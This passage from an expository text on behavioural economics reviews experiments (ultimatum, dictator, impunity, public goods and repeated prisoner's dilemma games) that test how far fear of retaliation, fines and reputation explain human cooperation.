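The experiment had three versions, each with ten proposers and ten responders who met a new partner in each of ten rounds. In every round the proposer had $4 and could offer either $2 each or an unequal split. The unequal split ranged over the rounds from $2.20 for her and $1.80 for the responder to $3.80 for her and 20 cents for the responder. Participants kept their earnings from all ten rounds. In the control version they played an ordinary ultimatum game that the experimenter could observe. In the anonymous version they played the same game, but the procedure kept the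 experimenter from learning who had chosen what. In the impunity version the experimenter could observe the choices, but a responder who refused an unequal split lost only his own share.

If all the players are selfish, the proposer should choose the unequal split every time and the responder should accept it. The table shows how often that happened in the last five rounds.

| Version | Can the responder punish an unequal split? | Can the experimenter see who chose what? | Selfish play by both players |
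|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Yes | 30% |
| Anonymous | Yes | No | 46% |
| Impunity | No | Yes | 100% |

Hiding the choices from the experimenter raised selfish play from 15 of 50 games to 23, and taking away the responder's power to punish raised it to all 50. The experimenter was watching those 50 games too, so concern for the experimenter's opinion evidently didn't lead anyone to choose the equal split. The result doesn't show that such concern never matters. In the control and anonymous versions, a selfish proposer had reason to avoid very unequal offers whether or not anyone was watching, which would hide some of the effect of being watched.

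The jump from 30% to 100% also overstates the effect of fear on proposers. A game counted as selfish play only if the proposer chose the unequal split and the responder accepted it. The other 35 games in the control version include both equal offers and unequal offers that responders refused, and fear had not deterred the proposers who made those unequal offers.

The 100% also does not mean that proposers who are safe from punishment have no generosity. Even the unequal splits gave the responder an average of $1 out of $4, or 25%, a slightly larger share than the average dictator gave in the $10 game of Forsythe and colleagues. A proposer who would freely give a quarter of her money could do so by choosing the unequal split in every round.

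Bolton and colleagues later found support for this explanation. Dictators who each divided ten separate dollars with ten different people gave about as much in total as those who divided one sum of ten dollars. People seemed to decide how much to keep from the whole session, not from each game. The available options also mattered. When dictators could give any whole number of dollars up to five, 56% gave nothing, but when they had to choose between five dollars and nothing, 93% did. Evidently, most people who would have given two or three dollars would rather give too little by their own standards than too much. An experiment that offers only two options can therefore miss a good deal of moderate generosity.

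Bolton and Zwick's impunity game also left one threat in place. The proposer still lost her money if the responder refused an *equal* split, so only the unequal split was completely safe. Responders hardly ever refuse an equal split, but Greiner (2004), in *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games*, replicated the game, altered it systematically, and found that proposers behaved as if such refusals were common.

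A proposer who is willing to give up 20 cents to be fair prefers $2 each to $2.20 for herself and $1.80 for the responder. But if she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that he will refuse the equal split, she expects only $1.60 from offering it, so being fair costs her an expected 60 cents. She may then choose the unequal split because she fears rejection, even though the game was meant to remove that fear. A researcher who assumed that she knew the real rejection rate would wrongly conclude that she didn't care about fairness.

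Greiner's result means that researchers can't infer how much proposers fear rejection from how often responders reject, because proposers may fear rejections that would never come. Proposers may also act as if rejection were likely without believing it is. Greiner argues that participants fail to foresee the other player's decision even one step ahead, and considers whether they follow rules of thumb instead. If a proposer is following a rule of thumb, an economist who calculates which belief would justify her choice will wrongly conclude that she fears rejection.

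Greiner returned to the ultimatum, dictator and impunity games in *Strategic uncertainty aversion in bargaining* (2023). The title suggests another possible reason for avoiding the equal split, which is that proposers may dislike having their earnings depend on a choice someone else has yet to make. A proposer with this dislike may choose the unequal split even if she thinks the responder would almost certainly accept half. Asking proposers how likely they think rejection is would help separate these explanations.

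### What the subtraction misses

If a man gives half as a dictator and offers half in the ultimatum game, subtracting one amount from the other gives zero, which implies that fear of rejection adds nothing to his offer. But he may be just as sure as a selfish proposer that responders refuse low offers. In that case, he would still offer four dollars if he stopped caring about fairness.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with a woman who gives two dollars as a dictator and offers four in the ultimatum game. The difference is two dollars, although fear alone might have led her to offer all four. The subtraction measures how much the threat adds to what people would have given anyway, not how much they would have offered from fear alone. The two amounts are equal only for people who give nothing as dictators.

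Rotemberg notes that a dictator might also be generous for fear that someone will find out what she did and punish her. Any such fear raises dictator gifts and shrinks the difference between them and ultimatum offers, which makes fear look less important than it is. Double-blind dictator games are meant to reduce this problem.

A more serious difficulty is that the power to refuse may affect what people think is fair. A proposer might feel that someone whose agreement she needs is a partner with a claim to half, but that someone who just receives what she gives has no particular claim. She would then give less as a dictator even if she had never worried about rejection.

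Dictator experiments show that ideas about entitlement can greatly change how much people give, even when the threat of rejection stays the same. Bolton and colleagues discuss two versions of a $10 game by Hoffman and her co-authors, in which the dictator was a "seller" who set a price that the "buyer" had to pay. Sellers who got the role by chance left the buyer $2.67 on average, while those who earned it by doing well in a current events quiz left $1.25. The buyer couldn't refuse in either version, so fear of rejection can't explain the difference.

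The choice of baseline can therefore change how much of an offer a researcher attributes to fear. Suppose the average ultimatum offer is $4.50, in the middle of the usual range. Subtracting the average gift of sellers chosen by chance leaves $1.83, while subtracting that of sellers who won the quiz leaves $3.25. The wording of the instructions may also matter. Dictators in Bolton and colleagues' experiments read only that they were playing a "game" and gave an average of $1.35, a dollar less than dictators who read that the money was provisionally allocated to both people.

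Entitlement affects ultimatum offers too. Güth and Kocher describe experiments by Güth and Tietz in which participants bid for the two roles at auction. The proposer's role cost about twice as much as the responder's, and proposers then offered about a third of the money and hardly ever half. Proposers may have felt that they had paid for a larger share, or expected responders to think so and accept less. To isolate the effect of the threat of rejection, researchers should at least assign roles the same way and use the same wording in both games.

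Matching the instructions can't solve the whole problem, because the power to refuse may itself influence judgements of fairness. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2015), in *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision Making*, found direct signs of this among responders, who rated the same divisions as less fair in an impunity game, where they had no power to punish, than in an ultimatum game. This was true even of equal divisions. If proposers also judge fairness differently in the two games, removing the threat of punishment also changes the norm.

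### Brain stimulation and imaging

Neuroscientists have used the same contrast to ask whether people rely on different mental processes when sharing voluntarily and when sharing under threat. *Neural components of altruistic punishment* (Du and Chang, 2015) reviews several of these experiments. In one, by Spitzer and colleagues, people gave more to an anonymous partner who could punish them than to one who couldn't, and parts of their prefrontal cortex were more active. Such a recording can't show whether the activity caused them to give more, or whether they gave more for some other reason and the activity reflected the accompanying worry or calculation.

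Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation*, tested whether activity in the right lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front and side of the brain, affects norm compliance. They applied a weak electric current through the scalp to make neurons there fire more or less readily. Participants divided money with someone who could punish them in some cases and not in others. Stimulation that increased voluntary transfers reduced the transfers induced by the threat of punishment, and vice versa.

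This result is hard to explain if people have a single level of generosity that a threat merely raises, because the current should then have raised both kinds of transfer or lowered both. Changed beliefs are also an unlikely explanation, since the current did not alter what participants believed the norm required or what punishment they expected. It seems instead to have affected how people acted on those beliefs. In a press release published by Medical Xpress as *Brain stimulation affects compliance with social norms* (2013), Fehr concluded that complying with a norm depends on a different brain mechanism from knowing what the norm is.

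The experiment also gives another reason not to use the gap between the two games to measure how likely a person thinks rejection is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stimulation lowers someone's voluntary gift from $3 to $2 and raises what she gives under threat from $4.50 to $5. The gap doubles from $1.50 to $3, although the punishment she expects hasn't changed.

But the stimulation results don't show why participants gave voluntarily. A participant who shared money with a powerless partner might have cared about the partner, followed a norm of fairness or wanted to look good to the experimenters, and stimulation that reduced the gift could have weakened any of these motives. The results also don't locate fear of retaliation in one part of the brain. The stimulated region coordinates activity across a broad network, as Scientific American's *Brain Stimulation Can Control Compliance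 with Social Norms* explains, and stimulating it affected giving both with and without a threat.

Cheng and colleagues studied responders. They scanned the brains of 32 people who responded to 36 ultimatum offers and 36 impunity offers, in random order. Each offer divided 50 yuan. In each game, 12 offers were equal and 24 were unfair, giving the responder between 5 and 20 yuan. On average, participants refused about 15 of the 24 unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where refusing punished the proposer, and about 10 in the impunity game, where refusing cost only themselves.

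The ten refusals are surprising given Bolton and Zwick's experiment, where no responder turned down an unequal offer in the last five rounds of the impunity game. The price of refusing may explain some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues paid each participant for only four of the 72 offers, chosen at random, so refusing 5 yuan cost less than a third of a yuan on average, whereas Bolton and Zwick's responders gave up money every time they refused. Cheng and colleagues also told participants that the proposers would learn of every refusal, so a responder in the impunity game could still send the proposer a message even though he couldn't reduce the proposer's earnings.

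Brain scans showed that in both games, unfair offers produced more activity than fair ones in the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with detecting norm violations. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when participants refused an unfair offer than when they accepted one, but only in the ultimatum game. The pattern suggests that people notice unfairness whether or not they can punish it, and that the power to punish affects how they decide what to do about it.

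The refusals had already shown that the power to punish matters. The scans hint at which stage of the decision it matters, but they don't identify the responder's motive. Cheng and colleagues discuss two accounts of what the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex does when a responder refuses an unfair offer. It may help the responder resist the temptation to take the money, or choose a response that suits the situation. Either account would fit a responder who wants revenge as well as one who wants to uphold a norm, and proposers have reason to fear both.

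## Public goods experiments that add or remove fines

An experimenter can remove the threat of retaliation from a public goods game by dropping the stage in which players fine one another. Fehr and Gächter did this with 112 students, who each played ten rounds with fines and ten without. The order varied between sessions, and students didn't hear about the second ten rounds until they had finished the first ten.

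The groups changed every round in the *stranger* sessions and stayed together in the *partner* sessions. Each player's screen listed the other three contributions in a new random order every round, so even partners couldn't build individual reputations, and no one could pick out a player to fine for an earlier round. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | All ten rounds | Final round |
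|---|---|---|
| **Strangers, no fines** | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| **Strangers, fines** | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| **Partners, no fines** | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| **Partners, fines** | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the final round with fines, 82.5% of partners contributed everything they had, whereas 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without fines. Strangers also contributed much more under fines, but they never settled on a common amount. Their most frequent choice in the final round with fines was 15 tokens, chosen by only 14% of them.

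Players did fine one another, even among strangers who had nothing to gain from improving one another's behaviour. Fines grew with how far a player's contribution fell below the average of the others. A partner who contributed at least 14 tokens less than that average received a mean of 6.8 punishment points, enough to take away about two-thirds of a player's earnings for the round. People who contributed more than the average received far fewer points, so a player could avoid most fines by contributing about as much as everyone else.

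Players saw what each member had contributed in the rounds with fines but only the total in the other rounds, so contributions might have risen because people dislike looking stingy, even to strangers who don't know their names. Fehr and Gächter checked this with two extra sessions that displayed every contribution but had no fines, and people contributed no more than before.

### Why contributions rise

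A player may contribute more under fines because she is afraid of being fined, because others are contributing, or because she has learned from the fines what others disapprove of. In Fehr and Gächter's explanation, the threat of fines gets selfish players to contribute, which gives conditional cooperators a reason to contribute too.

The timing of the changes helps somewhat to separate the motives. In the sessions that began without fines, contributions jumped in the first round with fines, before anyone had paid one or seen how others responded to the threat. All six partner groups in these sessions contributed more in that round than in the session's first round. In the sessions that began with fines, contributions dropped as soon as the fines ended. Players had just watched others contribute generously, and they'd had ten rounds to learn what others disapproved of. If either the example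 or the knowledge had been enough to sustain contributions, the decline should have been slower.

So these results are hard to explain unless somebody feared the fines, though not everybody needs to have feared them. A conditional cooperator who isn't worried about being fined may still contribute more when fines are added, because she expects fear of them to make others contribute more. She may then stop when the fines are removed, because she expects others to stop.

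Groups also differ in how they respond to fines. Eight of the ten partner groups finished at or near full contributions, but the other two finished at averages of 13.5 and 10.5 tokens. According to *The seeds of success*, a study of first-round cooperation, groups that start with high or low contributions stay that way. Its agent-based model accurately reproduced the rest of the game from the real first-round contributions and simple rules for how players react to past contributions and fines. This persistence looks like people following the group, but it could also be fear, since a player in a low-contributing group can contribute little without falling below the average and attracting a fine.

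Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, object that many analyses fail to separate the effect of being fined from the effect of seeing what others contribute. If a man contributes 4 tokens while the others average 16, and they fine him, he may contribute 12 in the next round to avoid another fine, or because he saw the average and decided to do his share. A researcher who looks only at whether contributions rise after a fine would attribute the increase to the fine in both cases. Raihani and Bshary cite experiments with pairs of players in which a defector's next move depended mainly on whether the partner had cooperated. Once the researchers took that into account, the fine had no additional effect. In some other experiments, people who had paid a fine cooperated less afterwards.

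Analyses of how players respond to fines are correlational, because players choose whom to fine and mostly choose low contributors. This mainly limits conclusions about the effect of *receiving* a fine. It is less of a problem when comparing rounds with and without the threat of fines, since the experimenter decided when people faced it. The threat may also change the behaviour of people who have never been fined. Skatova and Ferguson (2013), in *Individual differences in behavioural inhibition explain free riding in public good games*, studied people who expected punishment that never came. Whether they contributed nothing depended partly on behavioural inhibition, a trait that psychologists link to anxiety when punishment is uncertain.

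Kirchkamp and Mill (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation and the Effect of Punishment*, used the strategy method to compare people with and without the threat of a fine while holding other people's contributions fixed. Each of 144 participants in Jena, Germany, stated how much she would contribute at every whole-number average contribution by the other three members of her group, from 0 to 20 tokens. In one version of the game, nobody could fine her. In another, one randomly chosen member could take up to 10 tokens from her, depending on what she contributed.

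The threat of fines made most people match others' contributions more closely. Fear of fines therefore matters even when others' level of cooperation stays the same. The analyses that Raihani and Bshary criticise could not establish this. Fear of fines and others' contributions also seem to work together, as they would if people expected to be fined for contributing less than the group.

Fear of losing money can't account for everything these participants did, though. Contributing all 20 tokens cost a player a net 12, and the largest possible fine was 10, so a selfish player would always have preferred contributing nothing to contributing everything. The threat also increased the number of people who contributed nothing regardless of what the others did. Kirchkamp and Mill had considered beforehand that a threat might displace an existing willingness to cooperate if people take a fine to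 mean that free riding is permissible for anyone who accepts the risk. Overall, the increase in matching outweighed the increase in free riding.

### Immune players in cooperative groups

In an ordinary public goods game with fines, players face the threat of a fine themselves and are also grouped with people who contribute because of that threat. In *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans shows that punishment is not an altruistic trait*, Burton-Chellew and Guerin (2021) separated these two influences by making a minority of their 420 participants immune to punishment. An immune player has no fine to fear, but the rest of her group still cooperates because they can be fined.

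The starting point was an experiment in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002). Players never met the same person twice and could pay one unit of money to take three from someone else. Burton (2019) points out in *Ethics Submission*, the plan for the new experiment, that about 80% of those players punished somebody at some point. All of them could be punished too, so nobody could tell how much the punishers would have contributed if they had been safe from punishment.

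Burton's plan kept the groups of four and the rule that players never met twice. One member of each group could fine the other three but couldn't be fined, while those three could fine one another. Everyone knew the rules, including who was immune. The game was planned for six rounds but lasted five, because with two roles there was no way to run six without some players meeting again.

Before and after these rounds, participants also made strategy-method choices, once with human group members and once with computerized ones. A computer has no feelings and can't form an opinion of anyone, so a participant who matches its contributions may have misunderstood which choice earns the most money.

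On average, the players who were immune to fines learned to stop contributing, even though the people around them were contributing at high levels. This is evidence against the idea that the cooperation of others is enough to keep people cooperating. Many of the immune players still continued to fine others, which Burton-Chellew and Guerin call hypocritical.

Contributions usually fall over the rounds of a public goods game without fines, and *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* describes two competing explanations. Either cooperative people become disappointed with the others, or players learn that they earn more by keeping their money. An immune player had little reason for disappointment, so the gradual decline in her contributions is much easier to explain as self-interested learning.

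This is strong evidence against the idea that a typical person will match a cooperative group regardless of why the group is cooperating. It is weaker evidence against conditional cooperation in general, because the average can fall a long way while some immune players keep contributing. An immune player also knows that the others would be fined for contributing less. If they each contribute 15 tokens to avoid that, they haven't shown her any kindness that she might want to return, and they haven't shown that they would contribute by choice.

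There is evidence that people sometimes follow others' cooperation even when no fine compels them. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) varied how often participants' partners cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. When partners couldn't use punishment to enforce cooperation, participants cooperated about as often as their partners did. This doesn't flatly contradict the result from groups of four, because each player in a two-person game has more influence over the other's earnings.

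Someone who believes norms explain cooperation could also reply that a player who is immune to fines may think the norm doesn't apply to her. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that many people follow a norm only if they believe both that others follow it and that others expect them to. An immune player can see that others are contributing, but she may conclude from her exemption that nobody expects her to contribute.

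A norm proposed after the fact needs independent evidence. Researchers could ask participants beforehand what an immune member ought to contribute. If most say "as much as everybody else" and the immune players still stop contributing, the proposed norm doesn't explain why they stopped. The fines that immune players imposed don't show whether they held this norm. A player might fine low contributors because she thinks only the others have a duty to contribute, or for reasons unrelated to norms.

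Kirchkamp and Mill tested whether power, rather than safety, led immune players to stop, since people who can punish others might feel entitled to contribute less. In a third version of their game, the person choosing how closely to match the others could fine one of them but could not be fined. Participants in this role matched others' contributions more strongly than people in the game without fines. Their explanation is that power made these participants feel responsible for the group.

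That finding makes entitlement a less likely explanation, but it doesn't explain why these participants behaved differently from Burton-Chellew and Guerin's immune players, who were just as safe. The most likely reason is experience. Participants in Jena committed themselves once, before learning anything about the outcome, while Burton-Chellew and Guerin's players had five rounds in which to notice that contributing less cost them nothing. If so, some people cooperate at first even without fear, but stop with practice.

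*Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* found that giving one member the power to fine the others raised cooperation as much as giving it to every member, and left the group with higher profits. Nobody could fine the designated punisher, so a group can remain cooperative even when one member has no fines to fear.

### A threat or a message

People can also learn from fines what others disapprove of. In *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) gave players a simple message appealing to their goodwill. Cooperation reached high rates in games of many rounds, although nobody could punish free riders. A message can therefore raise cooperation without fines, but this doesn't show that fines work by conveying disapproval.

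Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, kept the fine but tried to make it a less clear sign of disapproval. A dictator received $20 and had to keep it all or split it equally with another person. In most versions, an outsider could then take $5 or $10 from the dictator. Some of these outsiders earned a bonus for doing so, and the dictators knew it. If fines work as threats, a paid punisher should be more frightening. But a dictator may not take a paid punisher's fine as disapproval, since the punisher may only want the bonus.

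In the first experiment, with 950 participants, the odds that a dictator would share were about a third lower with a paid punisher than with no punisher. Unpaid punishers made no detectable difference, and neither did the size of the fine.

A second experiment ran for 12 rounds and paid punishers 5 cents for each fine. Cooperation fell in the first round with paid punishers, before the dictators had any experience of them. Paid punishers fined 72% of dictators who kept everything, compared with 51% when punishers were unpaid. They also fined 23% of dictators who shared, up from 8%.

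The fining rates don't support the idea that sharing fell because of the extra fines on people who shared. If those rates applied to a $10 fine, a dictator facing a paid punisher would end up with $12.80 on average by keeping the money and $7.70 by sharing it. With an unpaid punisher, the figures would be $14.90 and $9.20. Sharing would therefore cost her $5.10 with a paid punisher and $5.70 with an unpaid one, so a dictator who cared only about money and guessed the rates correctly would have had slightly more reason to share when the punisher was paid.

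But the experiments are a poor test of how well threats work in general. Sharing cost the dictator $10, and no fine was larger than that. Even if punishers had fined everyone who kept the money and nobody who shared, a dictator would have ended up with $10 either way. The threat never made sharing the more profitable choice, so people must have had another reason to share. Alam and Rai show that a profit motive can weaken that other reason, but not that a large, reliable fine would fail to deter people.

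The dictators may also have been wrong about the rates. A dictator who expects a paid punisher to fine everybody may keep the money because she fears sharing $10 and then losing the other $10 to an undeserved fine. Alam and Rai addressed this by programming a punisher that always fined dictators who kept the money and never fined those who shared. Over eight rounds, sharing increased with both paid and unpaid punishers, but the gap between the two didn't close. This is evidence against the mistaken-fear explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a dictator who kept the money every time had no opportunity to learn that she wouldn't be fined for sharing.

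In a further experiment, punishers could fine only dictators who kept everything. Sharing rose in both conditions, but it rose much more with paid punishers, which removed the harm the bonus had done. The new rule protected people who shared and made clear what the fine was for. Alam and Rai credit both effects, but the experiment can't separate them.

Participants seem to have thought of fines mainly as threats. When Alam and Rai let receivers choose which kind of game to play and told them to aim for the most money, 42.5% chose a paid punisher and 33% chose no punisher. Picking severe, paid punishers reduced receivers' earnings by about a fifth compared with having no punisher.

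Windrich, Kierspel and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment*, varied the size of the fine. If a fine mainly signals disapproval, even a small one should make people fairer, and a bigger one should have a stronger effect. If people treat it as a cost, a small fine might make them greedier, because they would take a little extra to cover it. The 672 participants played a dictator game in which an outsider could spend €2 to fine the dictator €1, €2 or €6. Some dictators divided a gain between themselves and another person, while others divided a €10 loss.

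Dictators who divided a loss were more selfish, but they also responded more to the threat when the fine was large enough to matter financially. Pushing the whole loss onto the other person saves a dictator €5 compared with an equal split. A €6 fine that is certain to be imposed cancels that saving, while fines of €1 and €2 don't. This looks more like a response to the fine's cost than to its message. Participants in the loss version were also more likely to say that people should follow the fairness norm, and to believe that others thought so, even though they behaved less fairly. Windrich and colleagues describe the overall statistical evidence as rather weak, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

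A 10% chance of a 60-token fine, a 30% chance of a 20-token fine and a 60% chance of a 10-token fine all cost a person 6 tokens on average. All three should equally deter someone who cares only about her average earnings. *Deterrence or Punishment* (2026) reports a repeated public goods experiment that compared three schemes which, like these, had the same expected fine. All three schemes raised cooperation, but the one with a medium chance of a medium fine raised it most.

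This result doesn't fit risk aversion, which should make people fear the rare, large fine most. It also doesn't fit the common view that certainty of punishment matters more than severity, which implies that the frequent, small fine should work best. People may give little weight to fines that are very rare or very small, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

The same study found that the schemes worked mainly by discouraging free riding in advance, and less by changing people's behaviour after they had paid a fine. This helps to reconcile Raihani and Bshary's objection with Fehr and Gächter's results, because the possibility of a fine can raise contributions even if receiving one does little. The effect need not come from fear, because people also learn from the announcement of a fine what they are supposed to do, before anyone has paid one.

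### How far one design generalizes

Most of these experiments change only one feature of a game. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features at once. Their groups had from 2 to 20 members and played from 1 to 30 rounds. Some could chat, some could reward one another, and some could see what others earned. Each game with fines was paired with an otherwise identical game without them. The experiment included 7,100 people and 360 sets of conditions.

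Fines raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. A second wave of games, with new combinations of features, gave almost the same result, a rise from 74% to 82%. Fehr and Gächter also found a rise, but a much larger one, from 37.5% to 85% in their partner groups. Part of the reason must be that the newer groups already contributed so much without fines that they had little room to give more.

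Fines can leave a group poorer even when they raise contributions. With Fehr and Gächter's payoffs, ten extra tokens in the common project earn the group a net 6 tokens, but if one player then spends 2 tokens to take 6 from another, the group loses 8. Alsobay and colleagues therefore also measured each group's earnings on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything. On average, fines reduced this score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, although the second drop could be due to chance.

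The effect of fines varied widely around these averages. In the first wave, fines raised the earnings score by 43% at best (from 0.56 to 0.80) and lowered it by 44% at worst (from 0.78 to 0.44). These extremes are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers ran each pair of games only once and had to pool similar designs to estimate them. In the second wave, which repeated each design 8 to 12 times, the effects ranged from a 44% reduction to a 29% improvement. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that about a third of the variation they observed came from real differences between designs and the rest from chance.

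Communication between players was by far the best predictor of how well a group did with fines. Longer games made fines more beneficial only if players could communicate, so a researcher who varied only the number of rounds could have concluded that longer games make fines more beneficial or that they don't, depending on whether players could communicate. Starting everyone's money in the common project made fines work better when players could withdraw any amount, but worse when they had to withdraw all or nothing.

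These interactions are hard to predict. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict how well groups would do with fines in 20 new designs. The academics' average forecast and the laypeople's were both hardly better than guessing the same mid-range result for every design. A statistical model trained on the first wave had a squared error 53% lower than that constant guess, and none of the 553 people did better than the model.

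The amount that a fine took away for each coin spent on it was the model's least useful predictor. This doesn't show that fear of fines hardly matters, because the model predicted earnings, not contributions. A harsher fine can deter more free riding while also destroying more money when somebody imposes it, and these effects on earnings could cancel out. The researchers also warn that the model may have picked up quirks of the first wave.

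Fehr and Gächter's experiment tested one combination of these features: four players, ten rounds and no communication. It shows that the threat of fines can sustain cooperation under those conditions, but not how large the effect will be elsewhere or whether the group will profit from it. The immunity experiment has the same limitation. Its players spent five rounds among people they would never meet again, and an immune member who could talk to the same three people for twenty rounds might keep contributing. To find out how much cooperation depends on fear, researchers would have to test immunity in many different games, as Alsobay and colleagues tested fines.

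## Experiments that vary whether partners meet again

When two people will meet again, either can retaliate without paying to fine the other, by not cooperating next time. If a woman forgets to feed her neighbour's cat during his holiday, he may later refuse to feed hers, either to get even or because he now thinks she is unreliable. She loses her cat-sitter either way, so when she does feed his cat, an observer can't tell whether she feared retaliation or was protecting her reputation with him.

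Experiments can separate these motives by replacing the partner with a machine. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a robot that they knew would cooperate until they defected and then never again. The robot could retaliate, but it couldn't think badly of anyone, and nobody benefited from kindness to it. A player who wanted only money should have cooperated if the chance of another round was above 0.5. About 10% cooperated in the first round when the chance was 0.1, and about three-quarters did when it was 0.7. The threat of losing future cooperation can therefore have a large effect even when the partner forms no opinions.

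Most experiments with human partners can't distinguish fear of retaliation from strategic reputation building, but they can distinguish both from motives for cooperating that don't depend on meeting again.

### Random endings and known endings

People might cooperate more in longer games just because the games are longer. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) therefore had 390 students in Los Angeles play games with the same expected length but different endings. In half of the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. The chance of continuing was zero, a half or three-quarters, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, and the players knew the length. Partners changed after every game, and Dal Bó arranged the pairs so that a player's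 choices could not influence anyone she met later.

If all players are selfish and know it, the threat to stop cooperating can work only when the game ends at a random round. The table shows how often people cooperated, after three practice games, in games with an expected length of four rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random ending** | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
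| **Known ending** | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

The gap in the first round suggests that people were looking ahead. By the last round of the games with a known ending, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games, where the rate was 9 or 10%. Participants in the random-ending games don't seem to have expected unusually long games. When Dal Bó asked people to estimate the length of such a game, 93% gave the correct number or a lower one.

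First-round cooperation is 10% in single-round games, 35% in games with a known ending and 46% in games with a random one. These figures don't establish that reputation explains 25 points of the increase and retaliation 11, because some of the 25 points could also come from fear of retaliation. A known ending makes retaliation an empty threat only among selfish players. A partner who is a conditional cooperator may stop cooperating after a defection even if he gains nothing by it.

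Dal Bó also ran a more demanding test with two sets of payoffs. In both, a player earned 100 points by defecting on a cooperator and 10 by cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation paid 65 points and mutual defection 35 in the first version, and 75 and 45 in the second. Under the threshold formula for repeated games, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of continuing is at least 35/65, or 0.54, in the first version and 25/55, or 0.45, in the second. When that chance was a half, the threat was slightly too weak in the first version and just strong enough in the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first version and 19% in the second. In single-round games, mutual cooperation was if anything rarer with the second set of payoffs, so the payoffs alone don't explain the difference.

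Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data show that people need practice to respond this way. In their first repeated game, 51% of participants cooperated in the opening round when the future mattered enough to sustain cooperation, compared with 34% when it didn't. By the seventh game the gap had doubled, mainly because cooperation had fallen where the threat of retaliation was too weak.

People often failed to cooperate even when the threat of retaliation was strong enough to sustain cooperation. In one game, this required at least a 0.5 chance of another round. The actual chance was 0.75, yet very few people cooperated. A player lost eight times as much by cooperating with a defector as she gained from a round of mutual cooperation, so cooperating was worth the risk only if she was at least 80% sure that her partner would start by cooperating.

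Whether a game has a random or known ending doesn't always affect overall cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite public goods experiments by Lugovskyy and co-authors in which people contributed no more overall with a random ending than with a known one. But contributions fell further between the first and last rounds when people knew which round was the last.

Researchers can't distinguish selfish players from conditional cooperators who expect their partners to stop cooperating by looking only at a falling cooperation rate. To tell them apart, researchers have to hold the partner's choice fixed.

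### Separate choices for the last round

Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. After each round the game continued with probability 0.6. Before learning whether a round was the last, the first mover chose what to do if it was and what to do if it wasn't. The second mover made four choices, one for each combination of the first mover's action (cooperate or defect) and whether the game would continue, so she never had to guess what her partner would do.

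The table shows the main patterns among second movers and how often they chose each one.

| Pattern | Partner cooperates, game continues | Partner cooperates, last round | Partner defects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Defect | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Strategic | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | 33% |
| Reciprocal | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 6% |
| Always cooperates | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |

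The remaining choices, about 13%, followed other patterns. Reuben and Suetens call the strategic pattern "reputation building", but it fits fear of retaliation equally well. Someone who follows it may want her partner to think she is cooperative, or may expect him to stop cooperating if she defects.

The 44% who always defected and the 33% who cooperated strategically could all have been purely selfish, because the two strategies earned almost the same. Given how first movers actually behaved, always defecting earned an average of 48.1 points and cooperating strategically earned 48.0. A second mover gave up 11 points by cooperating with a cooperator. If her partner then cooperated until the last round and defected in it, she could expect to recover 10.5 points, half a point less than she gave up. If he cooperated in the last round too, she could defect and gain another 18 points, so a one-in-36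 chance of that was enough to make up the difference.

The strategic pattern accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperative actions. Reuben and Suetens calculate that to a researcher who didn't ask about the last round separately, 31% of second movers' choices would have looked like conditional cooperation, but almost two-thirds of those would have come from people using the strategic pattern. Conditional cooperation in a repeated game is therefore poor evidence that someone likes to return kindness.

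The method also helps to explain why cooperation, counting both players, fell from 48% when the game would continue to 15% in the last round. Reuben and Suetens attribute about 19 points of that 33-point drop to first movers who expected second movers to defect, and 14 to second movers who had been cooperating strategically. Less than one point came from second movers reacting to the first movers' defections. Most of the first movers who expected defection were right, since few second movers would have returned their cooperation.

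The exact shares are uncertain because they come from only 30 second movers. Reuben and Suetens reached the same conclusion in an earlier version of the study, with two different groups of participants. Answering hypothetically doesn't seem to have changed behaviour much. In two control versions, players knew before choosing whether the round was the last, and in one of them second movers also saw what their partner had done. Cooperation rates were similar, although 30 pairs in each version are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

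A norm could also produce the strategic pattern. Suppose a second mover believes that most people in her position return cooperation while a game continues, and that most defect at the end. If she wants to do what others do, she will make the same choices as a selfish strategist. The method fixes her belief about her partner's choice, but not her beliefs about other second movers. To rule out conformity, researchers would also have to measure or change those beliefs.

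### Past kindness and future favours

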